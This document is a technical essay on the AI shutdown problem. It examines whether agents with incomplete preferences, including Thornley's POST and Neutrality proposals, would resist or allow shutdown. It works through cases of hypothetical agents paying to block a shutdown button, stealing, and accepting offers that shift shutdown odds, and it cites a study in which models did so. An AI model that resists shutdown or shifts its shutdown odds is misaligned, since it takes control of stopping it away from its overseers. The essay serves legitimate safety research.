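A reader objected that the contract can still miss obvious gains. Suppose the only way from mushroom to pepperoni is through anchovy, and David waives the veto only one time in three. Even if both swaps come up, the pair will get stuck at anchovy two times in three. The authors replied that they didn't mean this to be the best possible contract. If any contract improves on the original preferences, those preferences weren't the best the pair could do.

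### From no strong incompleteness to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell also argue that an agent without strong incompleteness already acts as if it had a utility function. They start with each option in its own group and merge two groups whenever the agent has no preference between any option in one and any option in the other, until no more groups can be merged. Without strong incompleteness, an agent that prefers one option in a group to one option in another group prefers every option in the first to every option in the second. Numbering the groups from worst to best therefore gives a utility function.

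This treats any remaining gaps as ties, which is harmless as long as the set of options contains nothing that would distinguish a gap from a tie, such as a slightly improved version of one of the options. But the function ranks only options whose outcomes are certain. Expected utility also requires Independence, which the argument doesn't establish.

If both halves of the argument are right, strong incompleteness is unstable, because an agent that has it can improve its prospects by removing it, and then behaves as though its preferences were complete.

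### A case with nothing to gain

The claim that strong incompleteness always leaves room for a strict improvement is too broad. Suppose John and David are certain to start with mushroom and again get one offer, equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. With their vetoes in place, they end up with mushroom half the time and pepperoni half the time. If John waives his veto on anchovy with any probability above zero, they will sometimes end up with anchovy, so the recipe has to set that probability to zero. David's waiver then makes no difference, because they never have anchovy to swap. The recipe therefore changes nothing, even though their preferences are as incomplete as before.

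No other contract about these vetoes helps them both. Swapping mushroom for anchovy loses John a point every time, and in this case nothing later makes up for it.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that they hadn't dealt with trades that have no chance of occurring. Another reader raised the related case of changes that can't be undone. Two people who each want to live can't take turns being dead, so neither can make up for a loss now with a gain later. The same goes for an agent whose run ends permanently at shutdown, since it can bargain over which run it is heading for but can't exchange a run that has ended.

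Whether an agent has a reason to complete its preferences therefore depends on both the gaps in its preferences and the trades it expects. Wentworth thinks that a large world offers so many opportunities to trade that agents will usually have something to gain from completing their preferences. This is plausible for an agent that trades many goods, but harder to judge for shutdown, where the relevant trades are opportunities to change when a run will end, and designers can try to make these scarce.

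### What the authors leave open

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. The members are short-sighted when they trade, comparing only the pizza they have with the one on offer, but far-sighted when they sign the contract. This combination is odd in a single agent, though it makes sense if something outside the agent, such as a designer or a training process, sets its preferences beforehand.

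A far-sighted committee would sometimes swap for a worse pizza. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza would be worth having because the committee could trade it for sausage. The members should score each pizza by what they expect it to lead to. Those scores change as time runs out or as the members learn more about the vegetarians, so the contract would have to be a policy that covers changing circumstances instead of a fixed ranking.

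The argument also assumes that David and John agree about which offers are likely. If David expects many chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni and John expects few, there may be no probabilities they both accept, although they could bet on their disagreement. This problem is serious for a market but matters less for a single agent, which has one set of beliefs, unless some of its preference gaps come from unsettled probabilities, as in Nau's representation.

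Real contracts also take effort to make, and people who hide their preferences from each other can miss deals that would benefit both. Wentworth and Lorell tease economists that if markets really don't behave like a single agent, someone could get rich by arranging the missing contracts. Few people seem to have done so, which could mean that the opportunity is still there or that the contracts usually cost more than they are worth.

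### The same deal about shutdown

The argument applies to shutdown if we replace mushroom with a run that ends at noon with $50 earned, pepperoni with one that ends at noon with $70, and anchovy with one that ends at midnight with $90. Thornley proposes that agents satisfy POST. Such an agent prefers $70 at noon to $50 at noon, but has no preference between either noon run and the midnight run. Its preferences are therefore strongly incomplete, as are those of any agent that satisfies POST and cares how well it does.

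Wentworth describes such an agent as a committee of two, in which one member wants the button pressed and the other wants it left alone. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be heading for the $50 run or the midnight run. It then gets one chance to switch, and the run on offer is equally likely to be the midnight run or the $70 run.

| | Noon, $50 | Noon, $70 | Midnight, $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
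| Keeping what it has | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| After the deal | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The deal raises average earnings in the runs that end at noon from $60 to $70, and it doesn't change the average in the runs that end at midnight. But when the agent is heading for a poor run that ends at noon, it may now block the button and carry on until midnight. It may also get itself shut down when it is heading for midnight and could instead have a good run that ends at noon.

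A reader of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* asked why this is bad, given that the overall chance of a press stays the same. It is bad because people want the button so that they can decide when the agent stops. An agent that prevents some presses they want and causes an equal number they don't want takes that decision away from them in both cases.

The completed ranking also makes the agent willing to pay to change when it is shut down. A complete ranking needs an exchange rate between runs of different lengths. Suppose it treats a midnight run as worth $30 less than it earns. The noon runs earning $50 and $70 then score 50 and 70, and the midnight run earning $90 scores 60. If people are about to shut the agent down at noon with $50, it will spend $5 to block the button, because $85 at midnight scores 55. If it is heading for midnight and could have the $70 run instead, it will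 spend $5 to be shut down at noon, because $65 at noon scores 65. It would pay up to $10 in either case. Before the deal, it would have turned down both switches even if they were free.

Incomplete preferences were supposed to prevent this behaviour. If capable agents will make deals like this with themselves, then training an agent to have gaps in its preferences only delays the problem.

### What the argument needs

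When a reader asked where Wentworth and Lorell go wrong, Petersen answered that they rely on an agent that looks only one step ahead and leaves its default option only for something it prefers. Other agents with gaps in their preferences choose differently.

A short-sighted agent can gain from the contract even if it flips a fair coin at each gap instead of keeping what it has. In the original pizza case, with even odds throughout, such an agent ends up with mushroom 1/8 of the time, pepperoni 3/8 of the time and anchovy half the time. This is better than using vetoes but worse than the contract, which replaces the remaining mushroom with pepperoni. So Thornley's agents, which choose at random, would also gain from such a contract if they were short-sighted.

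The argument works only if the agent treats each offer separately. An agent that plans ahead can compare whole policies for responding to offers. Four policies matter in the original case, and under all of them the agent accepts pepperoni when it has mushroom.

| Mushroom to anchovy | Anchovy to pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Accept | Refuse | 2.75 | 1.5 |
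| Refuse | Accept | 2 | 2.25 |
| Accept | Accept | 2.5 | 2 |

Refusing both swaps is worse for both members than accepting both, so an agent will not refuse both if it never follows a policy that is worse than another by all its utility functions. Its preferences don't have to change. It still has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, and it can still choose among the other three policies.

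This is the core of Thornley's reply in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. The rule, which Thornley calls Caprice, gives the same result here as Petersen's DSM. An agent that follows Caprice has already moved the probability from mushroom to pepperoni, so a contract would change nothing.

### Planning without knowing the offers

Wentworth answers that real agents don't know which trades they will be able to make. When someone offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, David and John can't tell whether they will later be able to swap anchovy for pepperoni.

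Thornley replied that an agent can handle this by predicting what it would do in each situation it might reach and weighting the results by their probabilities. The agent in the table above already plans this way, since it chooses a policy knowing only the odds of each starting pizza and each offer. An agent that didn't know the odds couldn't plan this way, but it couldn't write the contract either, because it couldn't set the chances of waiving each veto so as to keep the chance of anchovy constant.

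The reply has a weakness, however. Caprice tells the agent to choose arbitrarily, or at random, among the remaining policies. If it picks each of the three with equal probability, it ends up with mushroom 1/12 of the time, pepperoni 5/12 of the time and anchovy half the time. Judged before the draw, committing to accept both swaps would be better by both David's and John's standards. The loss comes from the mix of policies rather than from any one of them, because the agent sometimes favours David and sometimes John when a consistent compromise would serve both better.

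The agent can repair this by treating the random draw as part of its plan and ruling out any draw that is worse than another available policy. It may still choose at random between accepting both swaps and accepting only one, as long as the one is always the same swap. This doesn't require a complete ranking either, but it limits how freely the agent can choose at random. A designer who trains an agent to choose at random between options it doesn't rank can't assume that every way of doing so avoids foreseeable losses.

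### What planning means for the shutdown button

A planner already does what the contract says, which is not entirely good for shutdown. If switching between runs is free, the planner will make the switches, as with DSM in the coin example, and so interfere with the button without having changed any of its preferences.

The planner and the completed agent differ once interfering has a cost. Suppose each change of shutdown time costs $5. Keeping what it has earns an agent an average of $60 in the noon runs and $90 in the midnight runs, while the deal earns it $67.50 and $87.50. An agent with a complete ranking like the one above scores the deal at 62.5 and keeping what it has at 60, so it takes the deal and pays the cost. An agent that requires a plan to be no worse at any length has no preference between the two.

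That leaves it free to refuse, which the completed agent isn't, but it is also free to accept.

Thornley raises another doubt about how planning affects an agent's preferences. An agent following a plan may reliably choose one option over another partway through, as if it had come to prefer that option. But people who prefer something will usually also give up a little to make it more likely, and it isn't clear that an "as if" preference would lead an agent to do the same. If it doesn't, the agent's choices to avoid a loss could make its preferences look complete even though, for some pairs of options, it would give up nothing to make one more likely than the other.

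### Agents that don't look ahead

The contract could still appeal to a short-sighted agent, but Thornley doubts such an agent would sign it. If the agent doesn't see that it could have had pepperoni, it won't notice that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change. If it does see this, it can plan instead of signing. So the pressure to complete an agent's preferences would have to come from someone else who can see further ahead than the agent can.

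Even then, completing its preferences may not help. Suppose a customer has no preference between plain mint and pistachio and looks only one step ahead. On half of all days, the shop will exchange pistachio for mint with chips, so choosing plain mint is a mistake. On the other half, it will exchange plain mint for an improved pistachio, so choosing pistachio is a mistake. If the customer chooses plain mint with probability p, the chance of a mistake is

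0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. Giving the customer a firm preference for either flavour changes nothing. If the day with mint and chips comes up 60% of the time, a customer who always chooses pistachio lowers the chance of a mistake to 40%. To lower it further, someone has to teach the customer to look ahead, and a customer who looks ahead doesn't need complete preferences.

Thornley also argues that a designer who sets an agent's preferences can choose to leave them incomplete. This answers the claim that the agent would complete them itself, but not the worry that training for competence might complete them against the designer's wishes. Thornley accepts that this is a possible obstacle.

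### Nothing to defend the gaps

Wentworth noticed that in all of Thornley's counterexamples, the agent is only indifferent between keeping the gaps in its preferences and filling them in. Thornley agreed that this remains a problem. An agent usually has a reason to protect its preferences, because if they changed, it would make choices that it now dislikes. But if it filled in a gap between two runs, it would choose the same one every time, and that choice is acceptable under its current preferences.

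A very small consideration could therefore decide whether the agent completes its preferences. If the agent is going to pick one of its permitted plans by flipping a coin, it could instead flip the coin now to pick a complete ranking that leads to the same plan. Its prospects would be identical, so it would prefer a complete ranking if having one saved any computing time. It would prefer not to change itself if doing so had a small disadvantage. A reader of the original post made a similar point about committees, whose members might dislike the effort of making the deal more than they liked the result.

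The two versions of the agent would behave alike as long as events followed the plan, but they could behave differently if something unexpected happened. For example, if an unforeseen chance arose to delay shutdown for $5, the version that had completed its preferences might pay, while the version with incomplete preferences could still refuse.

Another reader thought that gaps were fragile because an agent with them differs from one without them only in lacking a simple rule for breaking ties between things it values almost equally. That description fits someone who can't decide between two flavours of ice cream, but not an agent that has no preference between $50 at noon and any amount at midnight. One rule for breaking that tie would make the agent fight to stay on, and another would make it try to get itself switched off. But the rule could still be short, and an agent that doesn't mind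 which preferences it ends up with has no reason of its own to keep such a rule out, so designers who want the gaps to last will have to give it a reason.

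## An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down

An agent with a preferential gap between a short run and a long one is free to ignore the shutdown button, but also free to block it. Thornley's POST-Agents Proposal rules out blocking by adding conditions on how the agent chooses when it doesn't know how long it will run. A 2024 version relied on a principle called Timestep Dominance. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, which dates from 2025 and was last revised in July 2026, replaced that version.

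POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) rules out preferences between runs that end at different times and requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of runs that end at the same time. Those same-length preferences can be almost anything. One of Thornley's example agents cares only about making paperclips, to represent a machine with the wrong goals, and another cares only about its user's bank balance. The proposal only has to exclude the preferences of an agent that values resisting shutdown for its own sake.

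Developers would train the agent to satisfy POST. Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy most of the other conditions anyway.

| Result | What it says | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| POSL | The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries | Negative Dominance, Acyclicity, Non-Arbitrariness |
| Neutrality | It never pays a cost to shift probability between shutdown times | The condition against costly shifts |
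| No resistance | It never resists shutdown | Maximality, and resisting has a cost |
| Neutrality+ | It maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is | Expected utility within each length, the Ramsey Yardstick, Transitivity, indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries |

### From certain runs to lotteries

POST is about runs whose length and results are certain. If an agent were certain that blocking the button would give it a long run and leaving it alone a short one, it would have no preference and would sometimes block. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the wider world never has this certainty, because an attempt to block might fail and people might not press a button that the agent leaves alone. Each option therefore gives every length some probability, however small.

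Two lotteries are "same-length" if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if those probabilities differ greatly. For example, a lottery with a 99% chance of shutdown at the first step and a 1% chance at the second is same-length with one that reverses those probabilities.

Thornley argues that a competent agent must always be choosing between same-length lotteries, because if it gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could raise that probability. Even if God told the agent that its run would be that length, it would remain certain that God was wrong, and it might accept a bet that would lose it everything it had if God was right and win it nothing otherwise.

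This seems right for an ideal reasoner. But a real system could round a one-in-a-billion chance down to zero and still do ordinary work well. If it did that when reasoning about the shutdown button, it would again choose at random between blocking and not blocking.

Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL) extends POST to lotteries. Under POSL, the agent has no preference between two lotteries unless they are same-length. If the lotteries have no lengths in common, this follows from POST and Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. POST rules out any such preference because the outcomes differ in length.

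Lotteries that share only some of their lengths are harder. Suppose one option gives the user $3 in a short run for certain. The other depends on which of three equally likely cases holds, and gives $2 in a short run in two of them and $5 in a long run in the third. It seems natural to prefer the first option, which does better in two cases and isn't worse in the other. But a rule that says so leads in a circle:

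| Option | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option does better than the one below it in two cases and has a run of a different length in the third. F is better than A in the same way. An agent that followed the rule would therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and so on down to F, and then F to A, which Acyclicity forbids. Non-Arbitrariness rules out having only some of these preferences. It requires an agent with any preference between partly overlapping lotteries to have one whenever an option is better in a large enough share of cases and never worse. If the required share is higher than two-thirds, a longer table produces the same kind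 of cycle.

Non-Arbitrariness looks like the weakest of the three conditions. An agent could prefer A to B and have no preference between F and A, which would be untidy but not circular. The proposal can do without the condition, however, because Thornley thinks developers could train agents to satisfy POSL directly, using the same method as for POST.

### Paying to change the odds

Thornley calls the main extra condition "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". Suppose an ice cream shop is giving away cones and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. You have no preference between any two of the flavours. The server offers to make one flavour more likely for a dollar. Thornley says you would refuse, whether your lack of preference comes from ties or from gaps. You would also refuse if you had to pay only when a particular flavour came up, or if the shift made one of the flavours blander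 instead of costing a dollar.

To state the condition exactly, split lottery X into parts X₁ to Xₙ and lottery Y into parts Y₁ to Yₙ, all with positive probability. Suppose that

- the agent has no preference between any two parts of X,
- it likes each Xᵢ at least as much as the matching Yᵢ, and
- it prefers at least one Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ.

Then the agent prefers X to Y, however the probabilities of the parts differ.

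Neutrality follows if we split the lotteries by length. X₁ is what the agent expects from X given the shortest length, X₂ is what it expects given the next shortest, and so on. By POSL, the agent has no preference between parts of different lengths. So if X is better than Y at one length and no worse at any other, the agent always chooses X. It won't accept a worse result at any length to make another length more likely.

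In unpublished work, Petersen derives Neutrality from POST in a different way. He uses the classes of comparable outcomes from his results on trammelling, and requires the agent to prefer one lottery to another if it is better given one class and no worse given any other.

Thornley gives two more reasons to expect competent agents to refuse costly shifts. Suppose that on Mondays you can choose a flavour or spin the wheel, and on Tuesdays you have to spin but can pay to change the odds. It would be strange to be happy to spin on Monday and then pay on Tuesday, because if you care about the flavour, you could have chosen it for free on Monday.

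The other reason comes from training. A robot that fetches coffee might pick at random between two identical cups, and its user won't mind. But if it bribes the barista to hand it the right-hand cup, it wastes the user's money, and training will discourage that. Thornley expects this to generalise, because if a trained agent chooses at random between two things, its user probably doesn't care which one the agent chooses.

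Both reasons are more convincing for ties than for gaps. Someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music might still pay a small fee to improve their chances of getting into a conservatory. The fee is well spent by one of their standards and wasted by another. Refusing to pay is reasonable, but paying isn't obviously incompetent.

The argument from training has a further problem with shutdown, because the user may care a great deal about how long the agent runs, even though its developers trained it to choose at random between lengths. Someone waiting for coffee would gladly have the robot spend ten cents to stay on until it got back, so training for usefulness could reward the payments that Neutrality forbids. The agent would have to learn from coffee cups and similar cases not to pay to change the odds, and then apply that lesson to its own shutdown.

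*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) begins to test whether agents generalise in this way. In one prompt from its October 2026 update, a language model has to summarise a legal case. The model can write a script that makes a later shutdown more likely. This raises its expected score from 5.10 to 5.50 but lowers the score it would get at either shutdown time by two points. Four models that had learned to choose more randomly between certain runs accepted offers like this less often than models trained with an ordinary reward. But all four still accepted them in most of their answers, so in these models a lack of preference between lengths didn't reliably lead to Neutrality.

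### Allow or resist

The main example in the 2025 paper has the same numbers as Thornley's reply to Wentworth about blocking the button, but the agent now cares only about paperclips.

| | Short run | Long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, 90% chance | 3 paperclips, 10% chance | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, 10% chance | 2 paperclips, 90% chance | 1.8 |

As before, an agent that maximises its expected total resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because Allow is better at each length.

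One might think that the gap between short and long runs is enough to produce this result. It isn't, as we can see by describing the agent as a committee of utility functions. The members all want more paperclips in a run of a given length, but they disagree about how short runs compare with long ones. Let each member add its own constant c₁ to the value of every short run and c₂ to the value of every long one. For any member,

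The value of allowing shutdown is 0.9(1 + c₁) + 0.1(3 + c₂) = 1.2 + 0.9c₁ + 0.1c₂, and the value of resisting is 0.1(0 + c₁) + 0.9(2 + c₂) = 1.8 + 0.1c₁ + 0.9c₂, so allowing minus resisting is −0.6 + 0.8(c₁ − c₂).

A member favours Allow if c₁ is more than 0.75 above c₂, and Resist if the difference is smaller. The gaps in a POST agent have no maximum size, so the committee must include some members for whom c₁ is far above c₂ and others for whom it is far below. These members disagree about Allow and Resist. If the agent has a preference only when the members are unanimous, it has no preference between the two and will sometimes resist. Increasing what the agent gives up by resisting doesn't help, because some member will always value a long run enough to accept the loss.

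The condition against costly shifts therefore makes the agent choose Allow, even though some of its utility functions favour Resist. This conflicts with Independence. Dubra and colleagues' theorem shows that an agent that satisfies the standard axioms other than Completeness prefers one lottery to another only when all its utility functions agree. A neutral agent doesn't choose this way, and Thornley accepts that it violates Independence.

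Neutrality implies that the agent never resists shutdown if we add two premises. The first is Maximality, which in Thornley's form means that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and picks at random among the rest. The second is that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is better at some trajectory length and no worse at any.

Thornley thinks that resisting is costly in this sense in almost every situation, because it takes at least a little time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to make paperclips. The exceptions include cases where resisting changes how many paperclips the agent can expect from a long run as well as how likely a long run is.

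### Comparing gains at different lengths

So far the agent can choose only when one option is at least as good at every length. Useful work often requires giving up something now for a larger return later, and the agent never gets that return if people shut it down early. In Thornley's example, the agent earns money for its user and has a 1% chance of early shutdown whatever it does.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
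|---|---|---|
| Exploit | $1 | $1 |
| Invest | $0 | $3 |

Exploit is better in the short run and Invest is better in the long run, so Neutrality doesn't determine which one the agent chooses. To choose Invest reliably, the agent has to be able to weigh gains in runs of one length against gains in runs of another.

Thornley first assumes that the agent maximises expected utility when it compares lotteries of a single length. This gives the agent a separate utility function for each length, but doesn't relate their scales. The Ramsey Yardstick, a condition inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, relates them. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent gets a short run or a long one, and the agent earns $1 in one of them and nothing in the other. If the agent is indifferent about which run has the dollar, an extra dollar is worth the same in both.

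Developers could train this in two steps. They first teach the agent to choose at random between the two coin flips. Random choice could reflect either a tie or a gap, so they then rule out a gap by teaching the agent always to choose whichever flip they have improved, for example by raising the $1 to $2. Thornley proves that one such comparison fixes the relative scale for two lengths, given Transitivity and a weak form of Independence called indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries. Under this condition, an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries with the same chance of each length stays indifferent when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

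With these conditions in place, Neutrality implies Neutrality+. Write X_l for what lottery X gives the agent if its run has length l. For two same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent always chooses X over Y if

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where each sum runs over the lengths. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. In Neutrality+ those probabilities don't appear.

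In the example, Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3 and Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. The proof works by finding lotteries in between that Neutrality can compare:

1. Take a coin flip between a short run worth 0 and a long run worth 2.50. Invest is just as good in the short run and better in the long one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest to the coin flip.
2. Move 1.20 of value from the long run to the short one, which gives a coin flip between a short run worth 1.20 and a long run worth 1.30. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent between the two coin flips.
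3. The second coin flip is better than Exploit at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to Exploit.
4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

When there are more than two lengths, the agent can move value between two of them at a time, and the weak form of Independence implies that it is indifferent to doing so.

The committee's constants now cancel out. Allow scores (1 + c₁) + (3 + c₂) and Resist scores (0 + c₁) + (2 + c₂), so Allow is ahead by 2. The agent can trade off improvements to short runs against improvements to long ones, but it still does not rank long runs against short ones.

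Thornley suggests imagining that you were certain nothing you did could affect your chance of dying at any moment. You would still save and make plans if you thought you probably had some time left, but you wouldn't spend anything on trying to live longer. The agent acts as if it had no influence over when it is shut down, but it can know that blocking the button would keep it running. Thornley counts this as an advantage over proposals that make an agent falsely believe that shutdown is impossible, since that agent might discover the truth or distort its other beliefs to fit the false one.

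The agent still has reason to protect itself from damage. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a robot destroyed by a car hasn't been shut down. Its run continues until the signal comes, but it achieves nothing more. Suppose a litter-collecting robot knows that the signal will come at step 5. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of scoring 4 or 0, for an average of 2. If it waits for the traffic to clear, it scores 3. Both options have the same length, so the robot prefers the one with the higher average score and waits.

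### Complete preferences in deployment

POST and POSL leave many gaps in the agent's preferences. But Neutrality+ ranks same-length lotteries, and Thornley has argued that every choice a competent agent faces in deployment is between same-length lotteries. Thornley therefore concludes that the agent's preferences are complete over all the options it will have in deployment. The gaps concern choices between certain runs of different lengths, which the agent faces only in training.

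If an agent can rank every pair of options it will meet and still allow shutdown, incompleteness can't be what keeps it from resisting in any particular choice. This is surprising, because the proposal began by dropping Completeness. The standard axiom the agent breaks in deployment is Independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery can change what the agent expects to achieve conditional on a long run, and so reverse its preference.

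Thornley still gives incompleteness a "vital but indirect role". In training, developers teach the agent to choose at random between different lengths, which is supposed to make it ignore the probabilities of those lengths later. The proof also depends on the gaps in the agent's preferences, because an agent with complete and transitive preferences over certain runs would prefer some long runs to some short ones, and the condition against costly shifts applies only where there is no preference.

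The gaps in the agent's preferences explain why it would be neutral, but only the neutrality itself matters for shutdown. If developers could train for Neutrality directly, they might not need POST. Starting from POST is more practical because developers can easily see how long a run lasted and set up choices between runs of known length, whereas Neutrality concerns what the agent would do across a huge variety of gambles.

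In another sense, the agent does keep a gap in deployment. Wentworth judges preferences by what an agent would spend resources on. By that standard, an agent that strictly preferred midnight to noon would spend resources to make midnight more likely, and one that preferred noon would do the reverse. The neutral agent would do neither, however much its midnight run improved. Its preferences look complete in that it can rank the lotteries on the menu, but they look incomplete by the test that matters for the button, which is whether it would spend resources to get one length instead of another.

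The money pumps against incomplete preferences need options that the agent can't rank. If Thornley is right about same-length lotteries, a neutral agent will meet no such options in deployment, so it doesn't need a rule like DSM to get through those pumps safely. The pumps that could exploit it are the ones that Gustafsson and others have built against agents that violate Independence.

### Work or steal

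An agent that ignores how its actions affect the chance of shutdown will also ignore the chance that bad behaviour will get it shut down. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it will earn another $100 either way. But people will probably shut it down if it steals.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected total |
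|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1, 1% chance | $101, 99% chance | $100 |
| Steal | $2, 99% chance | $102, 1% chance | $3 |

Stealing is $1 better at each length, so a neutral agent always steals. This costs its user $97 in expectation. An agent that maximised the expected balance would work instead, because it would prefer to stay on and earn the $100.

Thornley has three replies. First, any agent that isn't perfectly aligned will sometimes do things that people don't like. Second, the damage is limited, because the agent lets people shut it down after it steals. Third, people can then retrain it. If they teach it to dislike theft enough that it values the stolen $2 at 0, the honest option becomes better at both lengths, and the agent works instead of stealing.

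The third reply matters most to the case for the proposal. Some AI safety researchers argue that alignment is especially hard because a powerful agent with the wrong goals won't let developers try again, so they must get it right on the first critical try. Thornley answers that developers would need to get only POST right on that try. They could correct everything else by shutting the agent down and retraining it as many times as they liked.

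This is a good answer for mistakes that people can notice and reverse. It is weaker for a single act that does permanent harm, because shutting the agent down afterwards doesn't undo the harm. The prospect of shutdown also doesn't deter a neutral agent, whereas an agent that wanted to keep running would have a reason not to alarm anyone.

But that reason can also work against people, because an agent that wants to stay on can protect itself either by behaving well or by hiding what it does. A neutral agent won't cover up the theft if doing so costs even a few cents and only delays shutdown. Its misbehaviour should therefore be easier to catch than that of an agent that wants to stay on, although there may be more of it.

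Retraining also fixes only faults that have already occurred or that someone has foreseen. An agent that has learned that theft is bad will still do anything else that slightly improves its results at each trajectory length, however likely this is to get it shut down.

### How much performance neutrality can cost

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that neutrality makes agents much less useful. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail for it, they are better off with the money. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can for each length of run but ignores that it could get a longer run.

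Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character asks for $10 to protect your car while you are away. You would rather not have paid whether or not you come back to a smashed windscreen, but you should pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley points out that this depends on your preferring to lose the $10 rather than the windscreen. The neutral agent doesn't prefer a long run to a short one, so its reasoning isn't mistaken.

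That defends the agent's rationality but not its usefulness, because even if the agent doesn't care, its user cares whether it gets the long run with $101 or the short one with $2.

Thorstad illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. Suppose it can collect 1 coin in a short run and N coins in a long one. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets N coins. An agent trained for POST picks each length half the time and averages (1 + N)/2. The difference, (N − 1)/2, grows without limit as N increases. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax" and thinks developers should hesitate to accept them when nobody has shown that the danger is real.

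The researchers' measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that expected score would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But an agent would have to choose the longer run every time to do well on that measure, which would violate POST. The researchers plan to train agents for Neutrality and test how well they pursue goals on a measure that isn't relative to the length of the run.

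In the coin example, the agent still gets more than half of what it could have had. Work or Steal is worse because the agent is choosing between lotteries. If the later payment is $1 million instead of $100, working is worth about $990,000 on average and stealing about $10,000, but the agent still steals to get the extra dollar. More extreme shutdown probabilities can bring its share of the possible earnings as close to zero as we like. So Thorstad's objection is stronger against a neutral agent in deployment than against the agents on the grid.

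Neutrality can also reduce performance when the agent has no influence over its shutdown time. In the investment example, suppose people announce that they are now 99% likely to shut the agent down early, up from 1%. Exploit is still worth $1, while Invest is now worth 3 cents on average. But the sums in Neutrality+ are still 2 and 3, so the agent invests.

Thornley shows that designers can avoid some losses of this kind by choosing the scale for each run length. If they make a dollar in a long run count for much less than a dollar in a short one, the agent acts as though long runs were unlikely. With well-chosen scales, it would do as well as an ordinary agent whenever the odds of each length matched what its designers expected and the agent couldn't change those odds. But the scales are part of its preferences, so they stay the same when the odds change. Users with a firm deadline would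 have to include it in the task, for example by asking for as much money as possible by noon.

How much this loss matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. On Thorstad's grid, the extra coins go to an agent that delays its own shutdown, which the proposal is meant to prevent. People who want the coins can leave the agent running. The loss is harder to avoid when only the agent knows that more time would help. Suppose it is due to be shut down at noon and could finish a valuable analysis by one o'clock. Writing a message to ask for another hour would make its work slightly worse whenever shutdown came, so a neutral agent wouldn't ask, even if its user would have agreed. POST allows any preference between runs of the same length, so developers could reward the agent for reporting how much time a job needs, and the user could then decide about the extra hour.

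## Where the shutdown problem can return for a neutral agent

Thornley's argument that a neutral agent won't resist shutdown depends on the premise that, for any way of resisting, the agent could instead allow shutdown and do better at some run length and no worse at any other. This premise fails whenever resisting also improves the agent's expected outcome at some run length. A neutral agent can sometimes arrange such an improvement for itself, because its preferences violate Independence.

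### A coin toss that reverses a preference

Thornley shows the violation with three lotteries, X, Y and Z, and a neutral agent that cares about how many dollars it earns. The agent prefers X to Y, but prefers a coin toss between Y and Z to one between X and Z.

| Lottery | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1, 80% chance | $1 and then $5, 20% chance |
| Y | $1, 20% chance | $0 and then $5, 80% chance |
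| Z | Never | $1 and then $0, for certain |

Choosing Y is like resisting shutdown, in that it makes a long run much more likely but reduces what the agent earns from one. A short run earns $1 under either option, while a long run earns $6 under X and $5 under Y, so the neutral agent chooses X.

Now suppose the agent gets Z if a fair coin lands tails, and either X or Y if it lands heads. Z adds a poor long run to the mix and so lowers the average for long runs. It lowers the average less if there are many good long runs to offset it, and Y has more of them than X:

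X mixed with Z: (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.6 ≈ 1.83
Y mixed with Z: (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.9 ≈ 2.78

Short runs still earn $1 either way, so the agent now prefers the mix that contains Y. Similarly, a school can raise the average mark in its top class by moving strong pupils into it, without anyone learning more.

### Paying to be bound

Before the toss, the agent would like to end up with Y if the coin lands heads, but it can foresee that it will choose X after heads. Suppose someone offers to bind it to Y for 25 cents, payable however the coin lands. Its Neutrality+ sum is 1 + 1.83 = 2.83 if it refuses and 0.75 + 2.53 = 3.28 if it accepts, so it accepts. It would pay up to about 47 cents, even though it could get Y for free by refusing the offer and choosing Y after heads.

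This is a forcing pump, and unlike the pump against incomplete preferences, it doesn't involve any gaps.

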